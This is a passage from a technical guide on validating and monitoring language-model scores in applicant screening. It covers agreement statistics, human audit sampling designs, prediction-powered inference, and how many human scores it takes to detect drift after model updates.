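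The answer can change for the correlation. If a model correlates 0.80 with perfectly reliable scores, a second rater beats more applicants only when a single rater's reliability is below about 0.35. For an excellent model, with a correlation of 0.90, the break-even point is about 0.70, because rater error then makes up most of the remaining disagreement. (These figures come from a large-sample approximation and assume that the employer already knows the reliability.)

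A second rating is also worthwhile when the result decides someone's application. For measuring agreement, though, the applicants with two ratings should be a random subset. If an employer rescores only the applicants on whom the rater and the model disagree and then recalculates the agreement, the second ratings will correct the rater's errors that counted against the model but not those that happened to match it.

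### The testing field's acceptance rules

Educational testing has standard rules for deciding whether a model agrees well enough with people. They come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*:

- The correlation or the weighted kappa between model scores and human scores should be at least 0.70. The reasoning is that the model then explains about half of the variation in the scores (0.70² = 0.49).
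- The degradation should be less than 0.10. This is the kappa between two human raters minus the kappa between the model and a human rater.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15. This is the difference between the average model score and the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores (or of both sets pooled).

Weighted kappa compares the disagreements that occurred with those that would occur if someone shuffled the scores at random:

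κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of applicants with human score i and model score j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and K is the number of score levels. The weight w makes larger disagreements count more. On a 5-point scale, w is 1/16 for a one-point disagreement and 4/16 for a two-point disagreement.

Unlike a correlation, kappa falls if the model's average or spread differs from the raters'. A high kappa is also much harder to reach than a high share of model scores within one point of the human score, which vendors could quote for almost any model. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, that share was between 82% and 95% because most essays had middling scores.

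The model would have failed the rule on average scores in the first of the federal employer's two later hiring waves. The gap was nearly four points, or 0.39 standard deviations, which is more than twice the limit, although Campion and colleagues described the averages as very similar. In the second wave, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations. Checking this rule also takes a reasonable sample. With 100 human scores, the invented employer could measure the gap only to within 0.14 standard deviations, so it could barely distinguish no gap from one at the limit.

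Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It measures how much better the model predicts an applicant's true score than a guess that gives everyone the average. The true score, T, is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. If M is the model score and MSE the average squared difference:

PRMSE = 1 − MSE(M, T) / var(T)

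Nobody can observe T, but an employer can subtract the variance of rater error from the mean squared difference between model and human scores. At the invented employer, with a reliability of 0.76, this gives 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. The variance of the true scores is 1.12² × 0.76 = 0.95, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.34/0.95, or about 0.64. The calculation again requires two human scores for some applicants. In the ETS data, 568 of 11,532 test takers had two.

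The same change to model scores can raise PRMSE and lower kappa, or the reverse. For example, the invented employer could stretch its model scores to spread as widely as human scores without changing any applicant's rank.

| Measure | Usual limit | Original model scores | Stretched model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | at least 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa | at least 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
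| Degradation in kappa | under 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Standardised mean difference | under 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| PRMSE | at least 0.70 (suggested) | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Stretching lets the model pass every traditional rule but makes its predictions less accurate. It doesn't change who advances if the employer takes the top fifth by model score, but it can if the employer averages model scores with human scores, because stretching gives the model more weight.

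The suggested minimum of 0.70 for PRMSE comes from an experiment on one question in an English test. Casabianca and colleagues started with very accurate model scores and made them worse in several ways. In the shortest version of the test, where the question carried 8.7% of the points, 98.8% of students got the same performance level from the original model scores as from human scores. When added random noise lowered PRMSE to 0.60, this share fell to 95.8%, and at 0.53 it fell to 90.5%.

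For hiring, 0.70 is too lenient. The question in the experiment contributed less than a tenth of the total, whereas the invented employer uses its model alone to decide who advances. Casabianca and colleagues say that PRMSE needs to be very high when model scores make up a large part of the result. They also mention a question with a PRMSE of 0.25 and a kappa of 0.86 to show that the measures can conflict. The two figures cannot describe the same scores in the same sample, since a kappa of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. They may come from different samples, which would be a reason to be cautious about PRMSE estimates based on a small subset with two ratings.

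### Errors near the cut-off and predictive validity

All of these measures average over the whole range of scores, but a hiring decision depends on which side of the cut-off an applicant's score falls. Two models can have the same correlation even if one confuses weak applicants with very weak ones, which changes no decisions, and the other confuses applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it.

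Language models may be particularly poor at distinguishing strong applicants. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, essays that people scored 6 averaged a model score of 4.0, and the typical model matched the human score on only 3% of essays that people scored 5 or 6. An employer can lower its cut-off to allow for this, but only if the model gives enough different scores. With whole-number scores, a cut-off of 4 might pass a tenth of applicants and a cut-off of 3 more than half, leaving no way to select a fifth.

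Employers should therefore also count the decisions that the model would change. In a random validation sample of 500 at the invented employer, about 100 applicants would have human scores high enough to advance. The model would reject about 44% of them (95% interval 34% to 53%). This estimate is much less precise than the correlation from the same sample, because only a fifth of the applicants contribute to it. Some of these rejections would be correct because the human rater had scored the applicant too high, and second ratings would also help identify those cases.

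None of the acceptance rules involves job performance, and testing predictive validity directly takes many hires. If the true predictive validity is about 0.20, a typical result would have an interval from 0.00 to 0.38 with 100 hires, and from 0.11 to 0.28 with 500. Performance measures are also often crude. In one of the five organisations that Liff and colleagues studied, a supervisor rated each new maintenance worker once, on a three-point scale, after three months. An employer that hires a few dozen people a year would have to pool several years of results, or rely on studies of similar jobs elsewhere, before it could say whether its model predicts performance.

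## Which applicants should people score?

To learn about all applicants, an employer has to give each one a known, nonzero chance of being scored by a person, however low the model's score. The applicants the model ranked highest are the easiest to score by hand, because people at the next stage read their applications anyway, but an employer that checks only these applicants can never find a false rejection.

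### When people score only the top applicants

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up. Employers face the same problem with job performance, which they see only for people they hire. Human scores avoid this problem because a rater can still read a rejected application.

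Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for having people score some of the applicants who would otherwise go unscored. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) say in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even if no hidden information influenced the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two conditions for a definite estimate. Among cases that look alike in the records, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. A strict cut-off on the model score meets the first condition but not the second.

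Scoring only the top applicants also makes the model look worse than it is. If the invented employer has people score only the 2,000 who advance, a true correlation of 0.70 between model scores and human scores will appear as about 0.42. This happens because these 2,000 applicants all have high model scores, and the narrower range lowers the correlation (an effect called range restriction).

For bell-shaped scores, the top fifth starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average, and its members average 1.40 above. The variance of their model scores is then 1 + 0.84 × 1.40 − 1.40² ≈ 0.22 of the full variance, so their standard deviation is u = √0.22 ≈ 0.47 of the full one. The correlation among them is:

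r(top) = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²) = 0.47 × 0.70 / √(0.51 + 0.22 × 0.49) ≈ 0.42

In points, the standard deviation of model scores falls from 0.78 to 0.37, while that of the scoring gap stays at 0.8.

The employer can run the calculation backwards, since it knows everyone's model score and therefore u:

r = (r(top)/u) / √(1 − r(top)² + r(top)²/u²)

Le and Schmidt (2006) describe this as by far the most widely used correction for range restriction and say it is appropriate when selection depends only on the score in question. It also assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter at every score level. An employer using it would therefore assume that the model works as well on the applicants people didn't score as on the ones they did, which is what the employer wanted to check.

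The correction also reduces precision. With 500 human scores from the top fifth, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.77. A random sample of only 200 applicants would give a slightly narrower interval.

### Sampling designs and weights

| Which applicants people score | What the scores can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top-ranked | Undeserved passes | No information on false rejections |
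| A simple random sample of everyone | Agreement, the average scoring gap and false rejections | Few cases of anything rare |
| A stratified sample (random within bands of model score, at a different rate in each) | The same, with more precision where the employer wants it | Misleading results unless the analyst weights the scores |
| Only those near the cut-off | Errors in close decisions | No information on applicants further away |
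| Those the model is unsure about, drawn at random with known chances | Overall averages, after weighting | Imprecise if the model misjudges its own uncertainty |

A simple random sample is the best default because employers can use it to answer questions they have not thought of yet. But each demographic group gets human scores roughly in proportion to its size, so small groups get few, and an employer may want to oversample them.

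A human score is most likely to change the results of borderline applicants, so scoring them can improve decisions. But it is a poor way to measure agreement, because the correlation of 0.70 would shrink to about 0.10 among the 1,000 applicants nearest the invented employer's cut-off.

Stratified sampling lets the employer sample mostly close cases while still checking some of the others. If scores follow a bell curve, about 500 of the invented employer's 700 false rejections a year are among the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off. The table shows a typical result if people score 500 of the rejected applicants, most of them near the cut-off. It ignores rater error for now.

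| Rank by model score | Actual false rejections | Human scores | False rejections found | Applicants each score represents | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 500 | 250 | 62 | 8 | 496 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 165 | 150 | 12 | 13.3 | 160 |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 35 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 500 | 75 | | 696 |

Without weights, 75 false rejections in 500 would suggest a rate of 15%, or 1,200 people. The weights correct this by dividing each finding by the applicant's chance of selection. An applicant with a 1 in 8 chance counts as eight people, and one with a 1 in 40 chance counts as forty:

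estimated total = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for a false rejection and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is applicant i's chance of being selected for human scoring, and the sum covers everyone scored by a person. The formula cannot account for applicants whose chance was zero.

This design estimates the number of false rejections to within about 160 people, compared with 200 for a simple random sample of 500 rejected applicants. A simple random sample would need nearly 800 applicants to match that precision.

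The employer should still not skip the bottom band. The figure of 35 depends on the assumption that scores are bell-shaped, and a model that mis-scores unusual answers, as the federal employer's may have done, could put many good applicants there. Because the band is sampled thinly, finding one more good applicant there would raise the estimate by 40.

### Auditing the rejected applicants

A simple audit draws a random sample from the rejected applicants and counts those whom a rater puts above the cut-off. If the true rate of false rejections is p and the employer wants to know it to within d, it needs:

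n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02², or about 456 human scores, which take 152 hours. The result is still fairly rough, since an interval from 3% to 7% of the 8,000 rejected applicants is anywhere from 240 to 560 people. The invented employer's existing random sample of 500 would include about 400 rejected applicants, enough for a margin of 2.1 points.

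If an audit of 300 rejected applicants finds no false rejections, the false rejection rate among rejected applicants is probably below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When an audit of n applicants finds none, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. A 1% rate would still mean 80 people wrongly rejected each year at the invented employer.

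These calculations leave out rater error, which inflates the count. Most rejected applicants deserve rejection, so there are many whom a rater can put above the cut-off by mistake and few whom a rater can wrongly leave below it. With the invented employer's rater reliability of 0.76, bell-shaped scores and a cut-off that a fifth of all applicants exceed, an audit by single raters would give these results:

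| False rejections among the 8,000 | True rate | Rate one rater per applicant would find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| 400 | 5% | 8.5% |
| 700 (the invented employer) | 8.7% | 11% |

A perfect model would therefore appear to reject 7% of these applicants wrongly. An audit of 300 would produce about 21 apparent false rejections, so an employer will almost always find some unless its raters are much more reliable or the model rejects only hopeless applications.

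If one rater scored each of the 8,000 rejected applicants at the invented employer, 870 would score above the cut-off, but only about 440 of them would be false rejections. A second rater should therefore score each flagged applicant without seeing the model's score or the first rater's. If the employer reinstates only those whom both raters put above the cut-off, about three in four will deserve it. This adds little work, because an audit of 456 applicants would flag only about 50.

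Second ratings of flagged applicants are not enough to estimate the rate, though, because they can only remove people from the count. Both raters would flag about 380 of the 8,000, or 4.8%, compared with the true rate of 8.7%. The first raters would also have missed about 260 false rejections. To correct for these, the employer also needs second ratings for a random sample of the unflagged applicants, weighted as before. Two ratings still leave some error. If two raters scored everyone in the audit, using their average scores would give a rate of about 10%.

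### Combining human scores with model scores

A random sample of human scores can also be combined with the model scores of everyone else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. To estimate the average score that people would have given all applicants, the employer takes the model's average and corrects it by the average scoring gap in the audit sample:

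estimated average human score = (1/N) Σ Mⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Mᵢ)

M is a model score and H is a human score. The first sum covers the N applicants with only a model score, and the second covers the n applicants with both. If the model's average score is 3.00 for the 9,500 applicants without human scores, and people score the 500 applicants in the audit sample an average of 0.10 points higher than the model does, the estimate is 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.10.

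The 95% interval for this estimate extends about 0.07 points either side, compared with 0.10 for the 500 human scores alone. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a variance formula from which the equivalent number of human scores follows:

n / (1 − r² × N/(n + N)) = 500 / (1 − 0.49 × 0.95) ≈ 935

Model scores for 10,000 applicants, combined with human scores for 500 of them, estimate the average about as well as 935 human scores alone. By Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb, model scores reduce the number of human scores needed by about r², which is 49% here.

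The figure of 935 comes from a refined version in *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which multiplies the model scores by a weight chosen from the data. The plain version does almost as well at the invented employer because the employer's model is calibrated. If the employer had stretched the model scores to vary as much as human scores, the plain version would be equivalent to only about 770 human scores.

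The method works only if the human-scored applicants are a random sample of the same population, or if the employer knows each applicant's chance of being chosen for human scoring and weights the scores accordingly. The model also must not have been trained on the human scores used in the correction.

The number of human scores needed also depends on the model's accuracy. *PPI++* says its intervals "always improve" on those from human scores alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only in very large samples. For bell-shaped scores and a very large pool of model scores, the refined version helps only if the correlation between model and human scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human scores. That threshold is 0.045 with 500 human scores and 0.35 with ten, so a correlation of 0.70 is well above both. A more practical problem is that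 the intervals tend to be too narrow when the same small sample is used to set the weight and measure the error.

The method helps less with checking a model than the figure of 935 suggests, because the employer's 500 human scores still count as only 500 for most of the checks in this process. The method makes the estimate of the scores people would have given more precise, but not the estimate of the average scoring gap, because an applicant without a human score has no known gap. It helps only slightly with false rejections. Among the rejected applicants, the three bands of model score explain about 12% of the variation in who is a false rejection, so using them this way would reduce the number of human scores needed by about 12%.

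### Scoring the applicants the model is unsure about

If the model's errors are larger for some applicants than for others, more human scores should go to those applicants. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, and make each case's chance of selection proportional to the prediction. They then use the same correction as before, with each gap divided by its chance of selection:

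estimated average = (1/n) Σ [Mᵢ + (Hᵢ − Mᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

In this formula, n is the total number of applicants, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person scored applicant i and 0 if not. In the best reported result, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than a conventional estimate.

An employer should expect much less. Suppose the scoring gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 for half the applicants and 1.06 for the other half, which gives the same overall variance as in the invented employer's case. If the employer knew which half was which, 500 well-chosen human scores would give an estimate about as precise as 600 random ones. If it mixed up the halves, the 500 scores would be only about as precise as 300 random ones, because a few large gaps would get very large weights.

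Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, trained a model on a few cases from an American post-election survey, and its uncertainty estimates were poor. Choosing people by those estimates gave worse results than choosing at random. They propose mixing the two methods, with selection closer to random when the uncertainty estimates are less trustworthy. They note that large language models are often overconfident.

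A fixed mixture may not improve on purely random selection. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the original experiment on the survey data and tried three other datasets. Purely random selection gave intervals about as wide as those from a half-and-half mixture, and often narrower.

More elaborate methods can do better. The method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns from the data how strongly selection should depend on uncertainty, and tailors selection to the quantity being estimated. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart was in patients above and below 40. Their estimates were about as precise as they would have been with nearly three times as many expert labels, although part of that gain came simply from using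 model predictions.

An employer starting an audit has no record of where its model goes wrong, so it should begin by having people score a random or stratified sample of applicants. After a year or two, it can test whether anything predicts the size of the gap between human and model scores. Even then, every applicant needs a reasonable minimum chance of being scored by a person.

### Models that learn which cases to hand to people

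The methods so far choose applicants in order to measure the model. Research on learning to defer chooses them in order to improve individual decisions. As *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts, early work trained a model together with a rule for passing cases on, and later work took the accuracy of the human experts into account. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule for a model that is already built. It should hand over a case when:

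expected error of the model − expected error of the person > cost of asking the person

The rule depends on how accurate the rater is. At the invented employer, the model's average squared error against perfectly reliable scores is 0.34, and a single rater's is 0.30. Replacing a typical applicant's model score with one human score would therefore reduce the error only slightly. Averaging the two scores would reduce it to 0.16, because the rater's random errors are independent of the model's. So when the employer hands an applicant to a rater, it should usually combine the two scores instead of discarding the model's, provided the rater has not seen the model's score. It should also hand over mainly applicants near the cut-off.

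Human time is limited, and a queue of waiting cases makes it harder to justify handing over another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must learn when to hand cases over under these conditions, with human answers arriving late and only for the cases it handed over. This brings back the selective labels problem. If the system wrongly learns to score a certain kind of applicant without human help, it stops handing those applicants over and gets no human scores that would expose the mistake. Having people score a small random sample of the cases the system keeps would reveal the error.

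### Hiring algorithms that explore

An employer can also advance some applicants because it is unsure about them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about a tenth of those interviewed were hired.

The researchers compared two models that chose whom to interview. The standard model picked applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for being unlike the applicants it had learned from:

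score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much information the training data contain about each characteristic. The bonus for a given kind of applicant shrinks as the model is trained on more applicants of that kind.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees |
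|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the applicants the models picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues weighted each interviewed applicant by the inverse of their estimated chance of being picked by a recruiter. An employer that draws its own audit sample knows these chances, but the researchers had to infer them from résumé data. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had screened out weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. Recruiters probably relied little on such information, because the company had assigned applicants to them at random and strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' picks.

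The study is good evidence that a model trained only on past selections can shut out kinds of applicants who would have done well, but weaker evidence that the gains from exploration outweigh the losses. The standard model still had the higher hire rate over the 16 months tested. The study analyzed old records, so the exploring model could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. It measured success by the company's own decisions to hire, and few of the people hired had performance ratings.

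Raters can score a rejected application, but the invented employer can learn how such applicants perform in the job only through exploration, which means advancing and hiring some of them. It could reserve 40 of its 2,000 places for applicants drawn at random from just below the cut-off. Few of the 40 would be hired, however, so it would take many years to get enough hires from this group to compare their performance with everyone else's.

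## How many human scores does it take to notice that the model has drifted?

The invented employer needs about 126 human scores to notice that its average scoring gap has moved by 0.2 points. Collecting them takes 13 weeks if people score 5% of applicants. To notice that the correlation between model and human scores has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60, it needs about 262 scores, which takes half a year at the same rate. Some checks need no human scores and work much faster, but they don't show whether the model is faulty or the applicants have really changed.

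### Sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in how model scores relate to the human scores or job performance they are meant to predict. It can have several causes.

| What changed | Example | How an employer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants | A new advertisement attracts career changers, whom the model underrates | People score a sample of new applicants |
| The way applicants write | More of them use a language model | People score a sample of new applicants |
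| The question or the job | The employer rewords a question | The employer knows the date and can plan for it |
| The model | The vendor installs a new version | The model re-scores old answers |
| The raters | New raters are stricter | Raters re-score old answers |

New kinds of applicants do not always cause drift. If stronger applicants apply, model and human scores should both rise. But the Center for Assessment warns that the quality of machine scores declines when the distribution of examinees' scores changes.

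When an employer rewords a question, Campion and colleagues suggest basing the total on the other five competencies while raters score the first batch of new answers. This would lower the total's internal consistency (how well its parts measure the same thing) only from 0.91 to 0.89. A changed job is harder to handle than a reworded question if the rubric stays the same, because the model's scores can keep matching the raters' scores while both reflect an outdated standard.

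Trained raters may drift little. Measurement Inc., a company that scores school tests, studied a large testing programme and found that raters had become slightly stricter on some tasks and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. An employer with a handful of part-time raters may not see the same stability.

### A fault that the correlation missed

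In the federal employer's first later hiring wave, the correlation stayed high at 0.75, but the model's printed average total was nearly four points below the raters' (53.12 against 56.86). The size of this gap is uncertain because the published table contains an error. The six competency averages add up to 56.90 for the model and 57.04 for the raters, which would mean almost no gap. The first-wave figures for factual knowledge are identical to those for managerial skill, down to the minimum and maximum, so someone probably copied them by mistake. If the printed totals are right, the true average for factual knowledge was 6.70 for the model and 9.48 for the raters, on a scale from 3 to 15. The second wave's averages add up correctly.

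The model also erred on the other competencies, averaging 1.38 points below the raters on communication and 0.82 above them on managerial skill. Because such errors partly cancel in the total, an employer should check each competency separately.

With fixed cut-offs, the model would have passed too few candidates in the first wave and too many in the second, compared with the raters. A third of earlier candidates scored above about 58.8 from the model and 60.8 from the raters. If the employer had kept those cut-offs, and if scores are bell-shaped and the printed totals are right, the raters would have passed 34% of the first wave and the model only 18%. In the second wave, the raters would have passed 29% and the model 35%. Adding four points to every model score after the first wave would therefore have widened the gap in the second.

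Selecting the top third within each wave would have avoided most of the damage, because a uniform shift doesn't change anyone's rank. The invented employer could do something similar by recalculating its cut-off from the last few weeks of model scores. But applicants in a strong month would then face a higher cut-off than equally good applicants in a weak one.

The gap is so large that 23 candidates scored by all three raters would have been enough for an 80% chance of noticing it, given the standard deviations in the table.

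### What an employer can watch without human scores

An employer can compare new applications with old ones for length, language and missing fields, and it can track the model's scores. At the invented employer, the average of a week's 200 model scores has a standard error of about 0.055. If the model starts scoring everyone 0.2 points too low, the weekly average falls by 3.6 standard errors, and about 27 applicants pass each week instead of 40. The employer would probably notice within a week or two, but a run of weaker applicants could cause the same drop.

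*MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that checks separately for sudden and gradual changes. One check compares the latest run with the past seven days, and the other compares those seven days with the past thirty. A sudden improvement also triggers an alert, since it more often comes from faulty data than from better performance. A hiring monitor needs longer periods because there are fewer cases. It also needs a fixed reference, such as the scores from the original validation, because a slow drift eventually shifts a moving average too.

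Changes to the model itself are easier to isolate. The employer keeps a set of old answers and has the model rescore them after every update, and at regular intervals in case the vendor has changed something without notice. The answers are the same, so any change in their scores beyond the model's normal variation comes from the model or the software around it.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, which are marked out of 1,000. Five changes of model version moved the average score by 19 to 133 points, two upward and three downward. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, equivalent to about 0.8 points on the invented employer's scale.

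Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Catching the smallest change required about 100. These numbers are low because re-scoring compares each essay with itself, so differences between essays don't affect the result.

Different people can advance even when the average score stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. For Mistral-Small, the update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Recalibration corrected the average but barely reduced the disagreement over individual proposals. The 59% is partly a result of crude scoring, since 93% of the proposals had the same score. Choosing 30% at random each time would replace about 70%. Still, an employer should count how many of its fixed cases cross the cut-off, as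 well as comparing averages.

Re-scoring old answers shows that the model has changed but not whether the new version is better or worse. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, therefore recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each version. It reports that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, so an employer that follows every release could need several validations a year. Correcting the average takes less work. In Sunkavalli's tests, 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct the 133-point shift to within about 13 points, although the model still disagreed with people about individual essays.

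### Unstable repeat scores

A model that gives the same answer different scores on the same day can appear to have drifted when it hasn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this noise by running every test case twice on the same model. The model doesn't change between the two runs, so any measured difference is noise. An employer can do the same by scoring its fixed answers twice before an update.

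Noise varies greatly between systems. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) submitted identical résumés repeatedly to several AI models. The standard deviation of the scores was close to 0% of the average for some models but reached 29.5% for one model on an underqualified résumé.

*Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, found similar instability in commercial recruitment software. Two of the group's staff applied to identical job listings on the platforms Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria scored the same CV for a legal job from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a cut-off of 6, two of the ten identical applications would have failed. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of ten identical applications for a technical job the same score. In Talenteria's AI video interviews, the same scripted answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

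These tests were small, with two applicants and free trial accounts. Talenteria has since replaced its GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5, so the figures may not describe its current product. The interviews also differed slightly, because the software made up its own follow-up questions and sometimes malfunctioned. Nobody compared the scores with those of trained raters, so the tests show that the scores were inconsistent but not how inaccurate they were. Talenteria (2026) replied, correctly, that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently, but an employer that relies on the score alone has no second opinion to average it with.

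Talenteria also told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with changes to the model or the scoring logic. At that pace, the invented employer's 5% sample would yield about 40 human scores per version, too few to detect a 0.2-point shift reliably.

### Detecting drift with human scores

The number of human scores needed depends on the size of the change, the spread of the scoring gap and how often the employer is willing to miss the change or raise a false alarm. For a shift of δ in the average scoring gap, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm:

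n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 7.85 × 0.8²/0.2² ≈ 126

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scoring gap.

For a change in correlation, the Fisher transformation turns 0.70 into 0.867 and 0.60 into 0.693, a difference of 0.174:

n = 7.85/0.174² + 3 ≈ 262

| Change to detect | Human scores needed | Delay at 5% sampling | Applicants scored by the model meanwhile | Delay at 20% sampling | Applicants scored by the model meanwhile |
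|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap moves by 0.4 | 32 | 3 weeks | 640 | under 1 week | 160 |
| Average gap moves by 0.2 | 126 | 13 weeks | 2,520 | 3 weeks | 630 |
| Average gap moves by 0.1 | 503 | 50 weeks | 10,060 | 13 weeks | 2,515 |
| Correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.60 | 262 | 26 weeks | 5,240 | 7 weeks | 1,310 |

If the model scores everyone 0.2 points too low and the cut-off stays fixed, about 160 fewer people will advance during those 13 weeks. Having raters score 20% of applicants reduces that number to about 40, but takes 667 hours a year instead of 167. The employer could use fewer hours by increasing human scoring only when there is a reason to. For example, after a vendor update, raters could score 126 of the first week's 200 applicants in 42 hours and then return to ten a week.

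A falling correlation takes longer to detect, and it also makes the model's decisions worse. If the correlation drops to 0.60 and the employer still advances 2,000 people a year, the model will reject about 1,010 of the 2,000 whom a single rater would advance, up from 870.

These calculations assume that the employer knows exactly how the model performed before the change. In practice, it has an estimate from its validation sample, which has its own sampling error. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for changes in distributions that allows for this. The equivalent for the average scoring gap, with n₀ human scores in the original sample, is:

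n = 7.85 × n₀σ² / (n₀δ² − 7.85σ²)

With 500 original scores, detecting a 0.2-point shift takes 168 new ones instead of 126. With 200, it takes 338. With 125 or fewer, the denominator of the fraction is negative, and no number of new scores is enough to detect the shift. Detecting the correlation's fall to 0.60 takes even more new scores. With 500 original scores, it takes about 540, which is more than a year of the invented employer's audit sample. This is another reason to collect more than 100 human scores when validating a model.

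### Control charts, CUSUM and sequential tests

The calculations so far are for a single test, but an employer that monitors its model tests it repeatedly. If it tests a separate batch of scores each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it instead re-tests all the scores collected so far each week, the chance over 50 tests is lower, but still about 32%, compared with 5% for a single test.

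One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that it often reduced false alarms to near zero but also made detectors miss more real drift. If the invented employer corrected for 50 tests, it would need about 270 human scores to detect a 0.2-point shift, up from 126.

Factories have long faced the same problem, and their methods suit an audit sample well. One of these, the control chart, plots each week's average scoring gap and raises an alarm when it falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors from the normal level. With ten human scores a week, the standard error is 0.8/√10 ≈ 0.25, so the limits are about ±0.76 points. Such a chart almost never raises a false alarm, but it is poor at detecting small shifts because it tests each week's average separately.

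A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds the weeks together. To detect an upward shift of 0.2 points, the employer subtracts half of that from each week's average gap, g, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + g − 0.1)

Weekly gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 would give totals of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. None of the three weeks is remarkable alone, but if such gaps continue, the total will eventually cross the alarm level. A second total is used to detect downward shifts.

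| Method, with ten human scores a week | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a 0.2-point shift | Average time to notice a 0.8-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 5% test each week | 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Control chart with limits of three standard errors | 370 weeks | 73 weeks | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM with an alarm level of 1.46 | about 370 weeks | 14 weeks | 3 weeks |
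| CUSUM with an alarm level of 0.85 | about 50 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

These figures assume that the scoring gaps follow a bell curve and that their normal level is known. For the invented employer, the method in the last row is the best choice. It detects a small shift as quickly as weekly testing does, with about one false alarm a year instead of two or three. Investigating each alarm properly takes about 40 hours of rater time (see the next part), and staff who have chased several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

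Sequential tests suit a question with a known starting date, such as whether last Monday's update changed the scores. After each human score, the employer calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under a 0.2-point shift than under no shift, and stops when this ratio crosses a limit set in advance. A test for a shift in one direction, with 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, would need about 80 human scores on average if the shift is real and about 50 if it is not, compared with 126 every time for the fixed test.

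### Has the model changed, or have the raters?

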